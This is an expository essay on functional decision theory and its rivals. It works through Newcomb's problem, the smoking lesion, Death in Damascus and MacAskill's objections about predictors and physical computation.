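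| | Someone tampers with the Paris display | 6288 + 1048 has a different value |
|---|---|---|
| The scribe's note | changes | changes |
| The Tokyo display | stays the same | changes |
| The colour of the Tokyo calculator | stays the same | stays the same |

The two columns correspond to two kinds of intervention, which Yudkowsky and Soares describe using the philosopher Charles Peirce's distinction between tokens and types. If the word "box" appears twice on a page, there are two tokens of one type. A CDT agent intervenes on a token, the act she is about to perform. An FDT agent intervenes on the type, which changes every token of it.

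The difference matters when two people who reason identically must each choose, in separate rooms, whether to cooperate or defect. They get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A CDT agent treats her twin's choice as fixed, finds that defecting pays $1,000 more either way, and defects. Her twin does the same, so each gets $1,000. An FDT agent chooses the output of the reasoning they share, so she compares both cooperating with both defecting. She and her twin cooperate, and each gets $1,000,000.

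When an FDT agent imagines a different output, she is supposed to change everything that subjunctively depends on it and nothing else. Yudkowsky and Soares think the older theories get this wrong, because a CDT agent imagines too little changing with her act and an EDT agent imagines too much.

### Common causes and Spohn's argument for one-boxing

Subjunctive dependence can exist without a common cause. Any two calculators on Earth share much of their history, which might explain their agreement, so Yudkowsky and Soares imagine calculators on opposite sides of the universe, built by humans and by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently. The displays would still agree, although no shared event explains why. A common cause is also not enough to produce subjunctive dependence. In the chewing-gum problem, a gene causes both the chewing and the abscesses, but the agent would still have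 the gene if its decision function had returned "abstain".

However, a human predictor who examines a human agent shares a causal history with her, and a simpler account may be enough for that case. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had been a committed two-boxer since 1976, but he came to think it was self-pitying to complain about a predictor who rewards irrationality. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he used ordinary causal arrows to argue that causal decision theorists should take one box.

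Spohn separates the act from the decision, which he defines as the whole complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention. The decision causes the act and may have other effects too. He illustrates this with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers an agent $10,000 if, by midnight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her feel awful for a few hours. A brain scanner checks her intention, and the payment depends only on the scan. If she leaves the decision until noon, she has no reason to drink, because the scan is over. If she decides before midnight, her decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, so deciding to drink is clearly worth it.

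In Newcomb's problem, Spohn treats the agent's decision as the common cause of her act and the prediction. An agent who decides to one-box thereby causes the predictor to put the million in the box. If we leave the decision out of the causal graph, we seem to see an arrow running backwards from the act to the prediction, but Spohn says this is only a "shadow arrow" left by the missing common cause. An earlier analysis by Ellery Eells had supposed instead that some unknown factor causes both the decision and the prediction. On that analysis, if the agent knows her own decision, her act tells her nothing more about the prediction, so she should take both boxes.

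He doesn't conclude that every correlation matters. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, he would smoke, since abstaining cannot remove the gene. But if the desire itself caused cancer by some route other than smoking, a rational person who knew this would not have the desire, and so would not smoke. He thinks Newcomb's problem resembles the second case.

Spohn's account requires the decision to come before the prediction, whereas in the usual story the agent makes up her mind in front of the boxes. Spohn suggests that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along and only discovers this when she deliberates, just as most of us believed that there are no polar bears in Africa long before anyone asked. The predictor could have noticed the commitment by observing how consistently rational she was. Spohn concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. A two-boxer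 can say that the predictor detected a standing disposition and that the agent's decision is a separate, later event, which brings back Eells's graph.

The logical node removes this difficulty because the output of a function has no date. In a 2017 conference draft of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which they published in 2020, Soares and Levinstein allow the prediction to have been made before the agent was born. She could not have committed to anything by then, but the prediction can still depend on what her decision function returns. The node also lets her treat her present deliberation as what matters, rather than an old commitment she is only now discovering.

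In exchange, FDT takes on a problem that Spohn's account avoids. The FDT agent has to imagine that a fixed function returned an output it does not return, while Spohn's agent only has to imagine that she had decided differently, which could have happened. If the predictor did read a settled commitment, both accounts recommend one-boxing, but Spohn's needs fewer assumptions.

There are other ways to draw the missing connection. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox* replies to Spohn by adding non-causal knowledge to a causal graph, and also arrives at one-boxing. Sjölander uses only causal arrows and includes a variable for the agent's decision theory. He compares this variable to FDT's node. The agent's theory might affect her eye movements, body language or brain activity, which the predictor might detect.

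Sjölander then asks which theory a policymaker should encourage people to follow. The answer depends on how much more likely the predictor is to expect two-boxing if people follow CDT instead of EDT. With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, EDT makes people richer if this difference is more than 0.1 percentage points. But a two-boxer can accept that result, because it is about which theory to teach and doesn't settle what someone should do once the prediction is made. Similarly, a CDT agent will accept a commitment to one-box before the predictor examines her.

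### The smoking lesion

If subjunctive dependence is more than correlation, it should distinguish Newcomb's predictor from a disease that is merely correlated with a choice. The standard test is the smoking lesion. In this thought experiment, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of them a fatal lung cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

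The numbers are the same as in Newcomb's problem, so if we rename two-boxing "smoking" and an empty box "death", the EDT and CDT models still apply and give the same verdicts. Gibbard and Harper concluded that a rational agent must either one-box and abstain from smoking, or two-box and smoke.

FDT needs a different graph, in which the only arrow from Fiona's decision function runs to her act. There is no equivalent of the arrow from the function to the prediction, because a tumour does not model her reasoning. She would have been just as likely to get cancer if her function had returned a different answer.

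Like the gene in the chewing-gum problem, the lesion affects what people do by determining *which* decision function controls the act. People with the lesion value smoking at $1,000, and people without it at −$1. These preferences give two decision functions, and Fiona cannot tell which is hers.

Suppose that she does have the lesion. Let *p* be the probability that she gives to having it, and let *q* be the probability that the other function would return "smoke". If she sets her own function to "smoke", her expected payoff is

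*p* × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − *p*) × ($990,000 + *q* × $1,000)

If she sets it to "refrain", the first $1,000 disappears and the rest stays the same. Smoking is therefore better by *p* × $1,000 ($200 if she thinks she has a 20% chance of having the lesion), so she smokes.

By the same reasoning, someone without the lesion finds that smoking would leave her slightly worse off, so she doesn't smoke. In a population of such agents, everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, so a doctor could diagnose the lesion perfectly by watching who smokes. But no one could have avoided the lesion by deciding differently, so smoking and the lesion are perfectly correlated without any subjunctive dependence.

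An FDT agent therefore one-boxes and smokes, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the smoking lesion problem is "badly confused" and advise philosophers to abandon it. They agree with Eells's objection that it requires people to choose without knowing what they want. They add that it is unfair to EDT. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so there would be no correlation between smoking and the lesion. The correlation can exist only if the EDT agent is among people who decide by some other method, and the problem is set up so that she isn't told this.

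Sjölander's equations lead to a similar conclusion. If the lesion does not affect people's decision theories or beliefs, it can influence smoking only when some of the population follow neither EDT nor CDT. The smoking lesion is therefore weak evidence for FDT, especially since CDT also gives the right answer and the tickle defence can be used to argue that EDT does too.

### Termites, a despot and a button

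Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a case in which better self-knowledge does not rescue EDT. An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether it is true and demands $1,000 by letter, but only if exactly one of the following holds:

- she has no termites and will pay on receiving the letter
- she has termites and will not pay.

When the letter arrives, an EDT agent pays, even if she knows her own mind perfectly, because if she pays, she can be certain that the house is sound. An FDT agent considers what depends on her decision function. The letter does, because the predictor worked out how she would respond to it, but the termites don't, so she keeps her money. A CDT agent also refuses to pay, so this case separates subjunctive dependence from correlation but not from causation.

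We may still have trouble deciding where an arrow belongs. Soares and Levinstein consider a case from James Joyce in which an agent can shoot a despot. A brain lesion, found in 20% of the population, gives people the nerve to shoot but makes their hands shake, so they always miss. People without it always hit. A hit is worth 10, a miss is worth −30, and not shooting is worth 0.

Soares and Levinstein do not allow an arrow from the lesion to the FDT node, because a lesion can't change what a fixed function returns. They suppose instead that the lesion affects some hard-wired process that sometimes overrides the function. When the function controls the act, the chance of a lesion is still 20%, so shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, and FDT recommends it. They admit that the people who shoot may do worse on average than those who don't, but attribute this to factors outside the function's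 control. They also say that filling in the story differently could change the right answer.

Soares and Levinstein draw the arrow the other way in a case from Andy Egan. An agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths, and she is confident that only a psychopath would press it. They take psychopathy to consist in how someone would act in various circumstances. Her decision function determines how she would act, so they draw an arrow from it to her being a psychopath, and under FDT she should not press the button.

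In a footnote, however, they allow that the button could be modelled in the same way as the lesion, with psychopathy partly controlling her acts. On that graph, pressing would be the better choice if psychopaths were rare enough. FDT's recommendation therefore depends on whether we treat psychopathy as a cause of her decisions or as a summary of them, and we can't determine which it is from the definition of subjunctive dependence.

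### Death in Damascus

CDT and FDT disagree in a case based on an old story that Gibbard and Harper introduced to decision theory. Death meets a man in Damascus and says he will come for him the next day. The man flees to Aleppo and finds Death waiting there, as scheduled in Death's appointment book.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the agent values survival at $1,000,000 and fleeing costs $1,000. Death predicts people perfectly and has already written down which city she will be in. She lives only if she goes to the other one.

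Let *d* be the probability that a CDT agent gives to her staying in Damascus. She trusts Death's foresight, so she gives the same probability to his having written "Damascus". When she compares her options, though, she treats the entry in the book as fixed:

- staying: (1 − *d*) × $1,000,000
- fleeing: *d* × $1,000,000 − $1,000

If she is 90% sure that she will stay, staying looks worth $100,000 and fleeing $899,000, so she starts to favour Aleppo. As she becomes more confident that she will go there, she also becomes more confident that Death will be there, and Damascus looks better again. The options are equal when

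(1 − *d*) × $1,000,000 = *d* × $1,000,000 − $1,000

which gives 2,000,000 × *d* = 1,001,000, so *d* = 50.05%. Soares and Levinstein use $1,000 for survival and $1 for the journey, and get the same answer because the ratio is the same.

As Soares and Levinstein describe Joyce's theory, the agent should keep raising her probability for whichever option currently looks better until she reaches this equilibrium. Joyce then permits either option. Frank Arntzenius, who proposed a similar method, thinks that at that point CDT tells her only what to believe. Soares and Levinstein assume she tosses a mental coin with a 50.05% chance of sending her to Damascus. Death can predict the toss, so just under half the time she pays to travel to Aleppo and dies there.

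An FDT agent stays in Damascus. If she sets her decision function to "flee", the book lists Aleppo, and she dies after paying $1,000 for the journey. If she sets it to "stay", the book lists Damascus, and she dies without paying the $1,000. This comparison does not depend on how likely she thinks she is to flee or stay, so she does not go back and forth.

Wasting $1,000 may not seem to matter much to a doomed agent, so Arif Ahmed added the option of paying $1 for a coin whose flip not even Death can predict. If the agent uses the coin to choose her city, she has a 50% chance of surviving.

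At the equilibrium, the CDT agent values both staying and fleeing at $499,500. (Yudkowsky and Soares give $500,500, which leaves out the cost of the journey.) She values the coin at $499,499, which is half of $1,000,000, minus an average of $500 for travel and $1 for the coin. So she turns it down, although she believes she will certainly die without it. The FDT agent also values the coin at $499,499, but she values staying at $0, so she buys the coin.

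### Dominance and the fixed prediction

Soares and Levinstein accept that some other version of CDT might recommend the coin, so they add a case meant to be a problem for every standard version. Survival is again worth $1,000, and travel to Aleppo is now free. The agent can also pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If she dies there, she gets to talk to the gods, which she values at $1,501, so she comes out $500 ahead. Surviving there would leave her $1 worse off.

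| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| She goes to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| She stays in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| She climbs Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Wherever Death is, climbing pays less than either alternative, so CDT rules it out. But Death always predicts correctly, so everyone who climbs gets $500 and everyone who goes to either city gets nothing. FDT and EDT both recommend climbing.

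FDT's notion of dominance holds the subjunctive dependencies constant, and under it neither city dominates Olympus. Yudkowsky and Soares also construct a third notion of dominance from EDT, under which refusing to smoke dominates smoking in the lesion problem.

A CDT agent who walks away from a perfect predictor with $1,000 will say that one-boxing would have left him with nothing. Like Yudkowsky's Bob, he imagines the predictor failing exactly when he decides differently. Yudkowsky and Soares think advice based on such a scenario cannot be trusted.

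A causal theorist will answer that the prediction is fixed. Spohn gives this as the standard argument for two-boxing before he departs from it. Death's perfect record covers only the journeys people actually made. If the book says "Damascus", it would still have said so had the agent gone to Aleppo. She would have lived, and Death's record would no longer have been perfect.

We often reason this way about other forecasts. If a forecaster who has never been wrong predicts a dry day and somebody then seeds the clouds, we expect it to rain and the forecast to be wrong. We don't conclude that the forecaster must have predicted rain.

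A defender of FDT can accept this because the cloud-seeder interferes from outside with something the forecaster had taken into account. The agent's deliberation is not outside interference, since it is what Death predicted. Bob and the timeless theorist still disagree about whether to imagine a different act or a different conclusion to the reasoning.

Soares and Levinstein hope that cases like Olympus will settle this, because they find the right answer much clearer there than in Newcomb's problem, where they admit intuitions are divided. Olympus does make CDT's advice look worse. But anyone who already accepts that two-boxing is rational even though one-boxers end up richer can also accept that staying in the cities is rational even though those who climb fare better.

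### Rival definitions

Online debate about FDT has produced another definition, for predictors who never run the agent's decision function. Suppose that 99% of brown-eyed people take one box, 99% of blue-eyed people take both, and the predictor looks only at eye colour. He is right 99% of the time, but everyone should take both boxes, because reasoning differently would not change anyone's eye colour. A predictor who studies an agent's earlier choices doesn't run her decision function either, but his prediction, unlike the one based on eye colour, seems to be connected to her reasoning.

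The rival definition says that a prediction depends on an agent to the extent that it relies on correlations that would survive a change in her source code. A program's source code is the text that determines how it decides, and for a person we have to imagine an equivalent. If a predictor relied on eye color and we gave a blue-eyed agent the code of a one-boxer, it would still expect her to take both boxes, so the correlation would break. If it relied on her earlier games and we gave her the new code before she played them, her choices in those games would change and so would the prediction, so the correlation would survive.

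This makes dependence testable, at least for programs, without requiring impossible suppositions. But the result depends on when we change the code. If we change it after the predictor has finished, the prediction stays the same, and the definition gives no reason to change it earlier.

It also answers a question faced by the agent's designer. A programmer who expects her program to meet a predictor can use ordinary causal reasoning to choose code that one-boxes. An agent already in front of the boxes cannot choose her code, and defenders of FDT stress that she chooses only what her fixed algorithm returns.

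Other participants in the debate replied that the original definition already covers the predictor who studies past choices. Suppose he has watched 100 earlier games and predicts whichever choice the agent made more often. Her decision function produced those choices, so arrows lead from it to each choice, and from those choices to the prediction.

This works if she decides the same way every time, but she can do better against this predictor. If she one-boxes in slightly more than half of her games and two-boxes in the rest, he will keep filling the opaque box, and her average winnings will approach $1,000,500. To do this, her function must take her record as an input and return different answers for different records. Her choices yesterday and today then come from the same function but from different computations. Yudkowsky and Soares's definition refers only to "the same function", but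 their equation intervenes on a function together with its inputs, so the definition and the equation do not quite match.

Another example from the debate has no second system, and nobody has modelled you. Someone offers $1,000,000 if the state of the universe a minute ago logically implied that you would raise your hand now, and someone else offers $1,000 if you keep it down. If physics is deterministic, whether the past state had that property depends on what your decision function returns, so a defender of FDT will raise her hand. The definition that requires two systems to compute the same function doesn't cover this case, but the looser definition that covers the scribe does.

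### Does the function explain the behaviour?

An objection from the same debate is that the definition gets the explanation backwards. An engineer who builds a machine to square numbers has the function in mind first, so we can say that the machine shows 49 because 7² is 49. The human brain is a product of evolution and experience, and nobody built it to carry out a function chosen in advance. We use a function to describe what the brain does and what it would do in other circumstances. On this view, the brain's behaviour determines which function it computes, so the function cannot determine the behaviour.

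If the objection is right, an agent who imagines having acted differently has no reason to imagine the prediction changing too. Her brain would have computed a different function, while the predictor's model would still have computed the old one and given the old answer.

Defenders have replied that FDT involves no backward causation, and that a decision procedure determines what a body does much as a sum determines what a working calculator shows. The first point is true but doesn't answer the objection, which is about what explains what, not about backward causation. The second only restates the claim in dispute. We can tell when a calculator has made a mistake because we know independently which sum it was supposed to do. When a person makes an unexpected choice, we usually have no such standard, and we may have been wrong about how she decides.

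Yudkowsky and Soares say they refer to a logical object only to simplify the exposition, and they take no position on whether functions exist apart from the systems that compute them. If we said instead that the agent and the predictor's model depend on each other, we would need another reason to imagine the prediction changing along with the agent's act.

An FDT agent needs a model in which her function's output is separate from the physical state of her brain, so that the prediction depends on her choice but the lesion does not. Linking her act to the prediction through her physical make-up, which led to both, would rely on the claim that if she had acted differently, her make-up would probably have been different, and so would the prediction. That would be reasoning backwards from an act to its causes, which interventions are meant to prevent. It would also bring back the problem of the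 lesion, since a smoker who had refrained would probably have had a different make-up too, without the lesion.

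## Does an accurate predictor compute the same function as the agent?

Yudkowsky and Soares drew the arrow from Fiona's decision function to the prediction by hand. The case for drawing it, and for one-boxing because of it, rests on four premises:

1. The agent's choice is the output of a computation.
2. The predictor reaches his forecast by carrying out that computation, or a faithful model of it.
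3. One computation has one output, wherever it runs.
4. When the agent weighs her options, she should let everything that depends on that output vary with it.

If all four premises are true, she should expect a full box if her reasoning ends in "one box" and an empty box if it ends in "both boxes", so she should take only one box. Premise 1 is built into FDT's equation. Soares and Levinstein rely on premise 3 when they say that all implementations of the same function give the same result for logical rather than causal reasons.

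Premises 1 to 3 imply only that the forecast will match the choice, which a two-boxer can accept. Premise 4 makes the match a reason to take one box. It requires the agent to suppose that a fixed function returned a different output, which would be puzzling even if the other premises were certain. Premises 1 to 3 are also open to doubt, and premise 2 is the weakest of the three.

### Does a person have a decision function?

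A program on a digital computer satisfies premise 1 by design. Its code and inputs determine what it returns, and engineers build the hardware so that stray physical details don't affect the result. The brain was not designed to exclude such effects. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Neal (2026) gives examples of accidents that could tip a person's choice between the boxes, such as a memory that happens to surface while she deliberates or a pencil lead that breaks during a calculation.

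We could still find a function by counting every physical detail of the agent and the room as an input, since those details fix what she does if physics is deterministic. But then only a near-perfect duplicate of her, in a duplicate room, computes the same function, and hardly any predictor could satisfy premise 2. If we count only her beliefs, wants and observations as inputs, many more systems could compute the same function. But a person with the same beliefs, wants and observations might take one box on Monday and both on Tuesday, and a function can't return two answers for one input. So adding enough detail to secure premise 1 makes premise 2 harder to satisfy.

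A defender of FDT can treat the broken pencil as we treated the cosmic ray that hits a calculator's transistor. The agent's reasoning usually determines what she does, but accidents sometimes interfere. This is plausible for somebody who reasons her way to a firm conclusion, and less so for somebody who picks on a whim. It even covers one way of choosing at random that Neal mentions, in which a person takes one box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. She doesn't know the result until she does the sum, but a predictor who knows her method and her number can do the same sum.

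How closely a predictor could match a real person is an empirical question. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of anyone, though thought may depend only on coarser features of the brain that a predictor could measure. Neal guesses that a simulation could in principle be very like the person it copies, but that simulations of some people would still quite often choose differently from the originals.

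### Predictors who use categories

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) objects that a predictor can succeed without modelling the agent at all. If Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box, the predictor might only check the agent's nationality. He might know how she chose on earlier occasions. Or he might paint the transparent box green, knowing that green is her favourite colour and that she will struggle to leave the box behind. The predictor doesn't have to be very reliable either.

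MacAskill argues that FDT, on its most natural reading, treats these correlations like the one between smoking and the lesion. It would then recommend two-boxing against most predictors we can imagine, even though the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to motivate the theory. Without an account of what subjunctive dependence involves, we can't check the claim that the forecast depends in this way on the agent's choice even when the predictor goes by nationality. MacAskill concludes that FDT is "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note".

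A commenter, Abram Demski, suggested to MacAskill that Yudkowsky and Soares could accept two-boxing in these cases. MacAskill answers that the argument for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor ran a simulation or used some other method.

A 1992 experiment by Shafir and Tversky, which Neal describes, gives MacAskill some support. They told 40 people that a program had used their answers to several dozen earlier questions to predict their choice in a Newcomb problem. They also said that 92% of the people who took one box had found the prize in it, against 17% of those who took both. No such program existed. Although nothing suggested that the program simulated anyone's thoughts, 65% of the participants took one box. But the stakes were about a dollar and the participants had little time to think, so the result is better evidence of first reactions than of considered judgements.

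Accepting two-boxing here weakens the case for FDT less than MacAskill suggests. Yudkowsky based his reasons for adding a logical node on calculators that do the same multiplication and on Andy and his copy, and those reasons don't apply to a predictor who reads passports. But a defender of FDT does have to give up any general claim that it makes people richer than CDT in Newcomb's problem, because followers of the two theories do equally well against the passport reader if they have the same nationality.

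### How well categories can predict

Neal describes how a predictor could use categories with present-day methods. The predictor sorts people by ordinary facts, such as where they were born and whether they have taken a philosophy course, and finds out what share of each group takes one box. Because people's answers to a hypothetical question would be unreliable, the predictor has to convince a sample of them that they face the real problem, if necessary by faking evidence of its accuracy.

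Suppose that 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% one-box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. If the predictor predicts the majority choice in each group, he correctly predicts 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. If he instead predicts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and a random 14% of the larger one, he correctly predicts 77% of each.

That is far above the 50.05% at which EDT starts to recommend one-boxing. But the agent must also believe that the figure applies to her. Neal describes a story in which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that such students overwhelmingly take both boxes, so she can infer that the opaque box is empty before she chooses. Unusual traits can also weaken the evidence. In one of Neal's models, the predictor is right 70% of the time overall, but an agent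 who knows she has a relevant trait that only a fifth of people share should estimate his accuracy in her case at about 56%.

Neal thinks an agent who faces a predictor of this kind should take both boxes. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, food and the books they have read. The predictor is right 80% of the time, perhaps because he has seen church membership lists or library records. If the agent knew exactly which influences connected her choice to his forecast, Neal argues, she would clearly do best to take both boxes, just as Fiona does best to smoke. Since this holds whatever the influences are, she should take both boxes even if she doesn't know them.

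Arif Ahmed, replying to a similar argument, says that the agent faces a different problem once she learns about the influences, because her choice is then no longer evidence about the box. An FDT agent can agree with Neal about most of the influences in his town, since her family's religion and the books she grew up with don't depend on what her decision function returns. But the predictor's figures also come from other people's choices, and some of those people may have reasoned as she does.

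### When other people reason the same way

In Neal's "impersonal" version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor makes a single forecast for everybody. If a sample shows that most people would one-box, he fills every opaque box. Otherwise he leaves them all empty. Each participant knows how large the majority is (80%, say) but not which choice it favours. If she thinks she is typical, she should expect to be in the majority whichever way she chooses, so EDT recommends one-boxing. Neal recommends two-boxing, since everyone finds the same thing in the opaque box and two-boxers therefore always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers.

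FDT's recommendation depends on how many people compute the agent's decision function on the same inputs. Suppose 10% of the population do, including everyone in the sample, and the other 90% choose for other reasons. The table gives the agent's payoff in three such populations.

| How the other 90% choose | The shared function returns "one box" | The shared function returns "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
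| 45% one-box, 45% two-box | 55% one-box, boxes full: $1,000,000 | 45% one-box, boxes empty: $1,000 |
| 30% one-box, 60% two-box | 40% one-box, boxes empty: $0 | 30% one-box, boxes empty: $1,000 |
| 60% one-box, 30% two-box | 70% one-box, boxes full: $1,000,000 | 60% one-box, boxes full: $1,001,000 |

The agent should take one box if the choices she and the people who reason like her make decide the outcome, and both boxes if they don't. If she is unsure, one-boxing is better whenever the probability that their choices decide the outcome exceeds 0.1%.

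Premise 2 is false in this example because the predictor doesn't model anyone's reasoning, but his forecast can still depend on the agent's decision function through the people he sampled. Premise 2 is therefore stricter than FDT requires. Likewise, a Scottish FDT agent has a reason to one-box if Scots one-box because most of them follow FDT. If their upbringing is the cause instead, she can take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000.

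Neal compares one-boxers with two-boxers in the same population, while the FDT agent compares the populations that would result from each output of the function she shares with others. Bob and the timeless theorist disagree in the same way, on a smaller scale.

The 10% is also doubtful. No two people have exactly the same beliefs, wants and observations, so on a strict count nobody else computes her function on her inputs. We would have to include people whose reasoning is close enough to hers, and FDT doesn't specify how close is close enough.

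### The calculator with reversed signs

Premise 3 is hard to deny mathematically, but it is also hard to say when two physical processes carry out the *same* computation. MacAskill imagines a calculator from a foreign country that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign only when ours would not. For 6288 + 1048, it shows −7336 instead of 7336.

MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours but puts a minus sign in front of answers we would expect to be positive. If the sign means what it means to us, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then makes the answer negative, so it runs a different algorithm. If people in that country use the sign to mark positive numbers, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks there is no deeper fact about which algorithm the foreign calculator is running. Even when a predictor simulates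 the agent, then, whether the predictor has run the agent's algorithm depends on how we interpret the machine that runs the simulation. FDT would recommend one-boxing on one interpretation and two-boxing on another.

The agent cares about what is in the box, which doesn't depend on how we interpret the machine's computation. Suppose the predictor's machine prints "two" when its model of her takes one box, and the predictor, knowing this, fills the box whenever he reads "two". The box is full in the same cases whether we say the machine runs her algorithm in an odd notation or runs a different algorithm. FDT needs only a reliable translation between her output and the machine's, and the predictor's rule for filling the box.

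Programmers routinely translate programs from one language to another. One example from the online debate has two agents that are identical except that one is written in an ordinary programming language and the other in a language that swaps capital and small letters. Translating a program between these languages provably never changes what it does, so we can infer that the agents will make the same choice. Two programs can also compute the same function using different algorithms. For example, two sorting programs may work differently but return the same list for every input.

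MacAskill also expects trouble from accounts of physical computation. Most say that a process carries out a computation if some mapping takes its physical states to the computation's steps. Because there are a great many mappings, some process in the US economy might happen to match the agent's decision function. If so, when she supposed a different output, she would also have to suppose a different economy, even though the economy has nothing to do with her choice between the boxes.

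A defender of FDT could require that we can state the mapping without first working out what the agent will do. "Reverse the sign" meets this requirement because it works for every sum, including sums that nobody has done. A mapping from share prices to the agent's decision would not, because we would have to learn her decision first and then fit the mapping to it. This requirement seems to rule out saying that the economy computes the same function as the agent, but it sets no limit on how complicated a mapping may be.

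There is a gap between premises 2 and 3 that translations don't close. Premise 2 allows the predictor to use a faithful model, and a model that gives the agent's answer for 99 inputs out of 100 computes a different function from hers. Premise 3 covers only a single computation, so it doesn't imply that the model would have returned "both boxes" on this occasion if her function had.

### Small changes in the predictor

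MacAskill argues that tiny changes in the predictor can reverse FDT's recommendation, because FDT treats a model of the agent so differently from a mere correlation. He imagines a physical condition, like the lesion, that inclines people to one-box and also causes money to end up in the opaque box. In this case, FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose the money gets there because a person checks each participant for the condition and fills the box if he finds it. MacAskill presumes that FDT would then recommend one-boxing, because somebody is making a prediction, and he asks why a person's involvement should matter so much.

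Defenders of FDT can reply that it makes no difference. Someone who only checks for a physical condition isn't evaluating the agent's decision function, so the agent should take both boxes in either case.

MacAskill's other example is harder to answer. It starts with the physical condition, which gradually becomes more complicated and more like an agent until it is a predictor. FDT recommends taking both boxes at the start of this sequence and one box at the end. Somewhere in between, a tiny physical change must reverse the recommendation, which MacAskill finds very implausible.

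We can see how serious this is by working through a mixed case. With probability *s*, the predictor runs an exact model of the agent. Otherwise he goes by her nationality, which leads him to predict one-boxing with probability *c*, whatever her decision function returns. Her expected payoffs are:

- one-boxing: *s* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *s*) × *c* × $1,000,000
- two-boxing: $1,000 + (1 − *s*) × *c* × $1,000,000

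The terms containing *c* are identical, so what her nationality suggests makes no difference. One-boxing is better by *s* × $1,000,000 − $1,000, which is positive when *s* exceeds 0.1%.

| Probability of an exact model (*s*) | Advantage of one-boxing |
|---|---|
| 0% | −$1,000 |
| 0.05% | −$500 |
| 0.1% | $0 |
| 0.2% | $1,000 |
| 1% | $9,000 |
| 100% | $999,000 |

The recommendation flips at 0.1%, but the difference in expected payoff between the two options changes smoothly. The options are worth the same at that point, so an agent who slightly misjudges *s* there loses almost nothing. Any theory that compares expected payoffs, including EDT and CDT, has such points.

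The low threshold also weakens the complaint that FDT recommends two-boxing against most predictors. An agent who sees more than a 0.1% chance that the predictor is modelling her exactly should take one box. The threshold depends on the size of the prizes, however. If the opaque box could hold only $10,000, the chance would have to exceed 10%.

The calculation doesn't specify what determines *s*. In the mixed case, the predictor uses one of two clear-cut methods and the agent doesn't know which. But in MacAskill's sequence, the agent may know every physical detail of the process and still wonder whether it counts as a model of her. MacAskill believes there is no fact about that, and if he is right, *s* isn't the probability of anything.

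She can't infer *s* from the predictor's record either. The predictor with two groups was right 77% of the time without modelling anyone. A predictor who ran an exact model 54% of the time and otherwise tossed a coin would have the same record. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 against the predictor who uses groups if nobody in them shares her reasoning, but one-boxing is better by $539,000 against the predictor who uses a model.

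One could instead treat *s* as the share of changes to the agent's source code that would alter the forecast. A process in the middle of MacAskill's sequence might respond to only some changes. But FDT doesn't specify which changes to count or how much weight to give each.

### Pragmatic functional decision theory

A "pragmatic" version of FDT, also from the online debate, makes *s* depend on the agent's evidence. The agent starts with the act that CDT recommends. She then searches the world for processes that are *isomorphic* to her own decision process, meaning that we can turn one into the other by relabelling inputs and outputs, as with the two calculators. For each candidate, she works out what she would gain if her choice also set the other process's output. She weights this gain by the probability that the match is real, and assumes that otherwise the world behaves as in CDT's model.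 If no candidate improves on the CDT act, she performs that act.

The agent judges whether a match is real the way people ordinarily judge whether two programs do the same thing. She can compare their code, or give them the same inputs and try to make them disagree. If someone claims to predict well, she can run randomized trials to check that he isn't relying on a superficial correlation, such as a gene. In effect, she does the mixed calculation, using the probability of a match as *s*.

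The agent takes both boxes against a predictor who goes by nationality, because she finds no match between that method and her own reasoning, but she takes one box against a predictor who simulates her. If she were clever enough to tell whether she was inside the simulation, she would take one box inside it and both outside. The proposal also has her usually take both boxes against a human who is a shrewd judge of people. This is hard to reconcile with the proposal's own method when the prizes are $1,000 and $1,000,000, because even a 1% chance that his instinct tracks her reasoning would make one-boxing better by $9,000 on average.

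This version doesn't require a fact about which processes really run the same algorithm, so the reversed-sign calculator isn't an objection to it. But it does imply that two agents in the same situation may rightly choose differently because one is better at finding matches. *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), published by MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT, includes a similarly modest suggestion from an unnamed correspondent. On this suggestion, people's mistake is in how they formalize problems with very good predictors, not in their decision theories. FDT would then be a way of formalizing such problems so that the standard methods give the right answer.

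The pragmatic version still relies on premise 4. Once the agent has found a match, she assumes that her choice also sets the other process's output. A causal theorist can grant that the two processes are isomorphic and still ask what justifies this assumption.

### The agent may be the simulation

If the predictor simulates the agent in enough detail, CDT may have its own reason to recommend one-boxing. Neal presents this argument, which he and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had each made in earlier work. A detailed enough simulation of the agent would itself be a conscious person, who would also experience standing in front of two boxes. An agent who knows how the predictor works therefore can't tell whether she is the real participant or the simulated one.

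If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is simulated, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real opaque box. At even odds, one-boxing is better by

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

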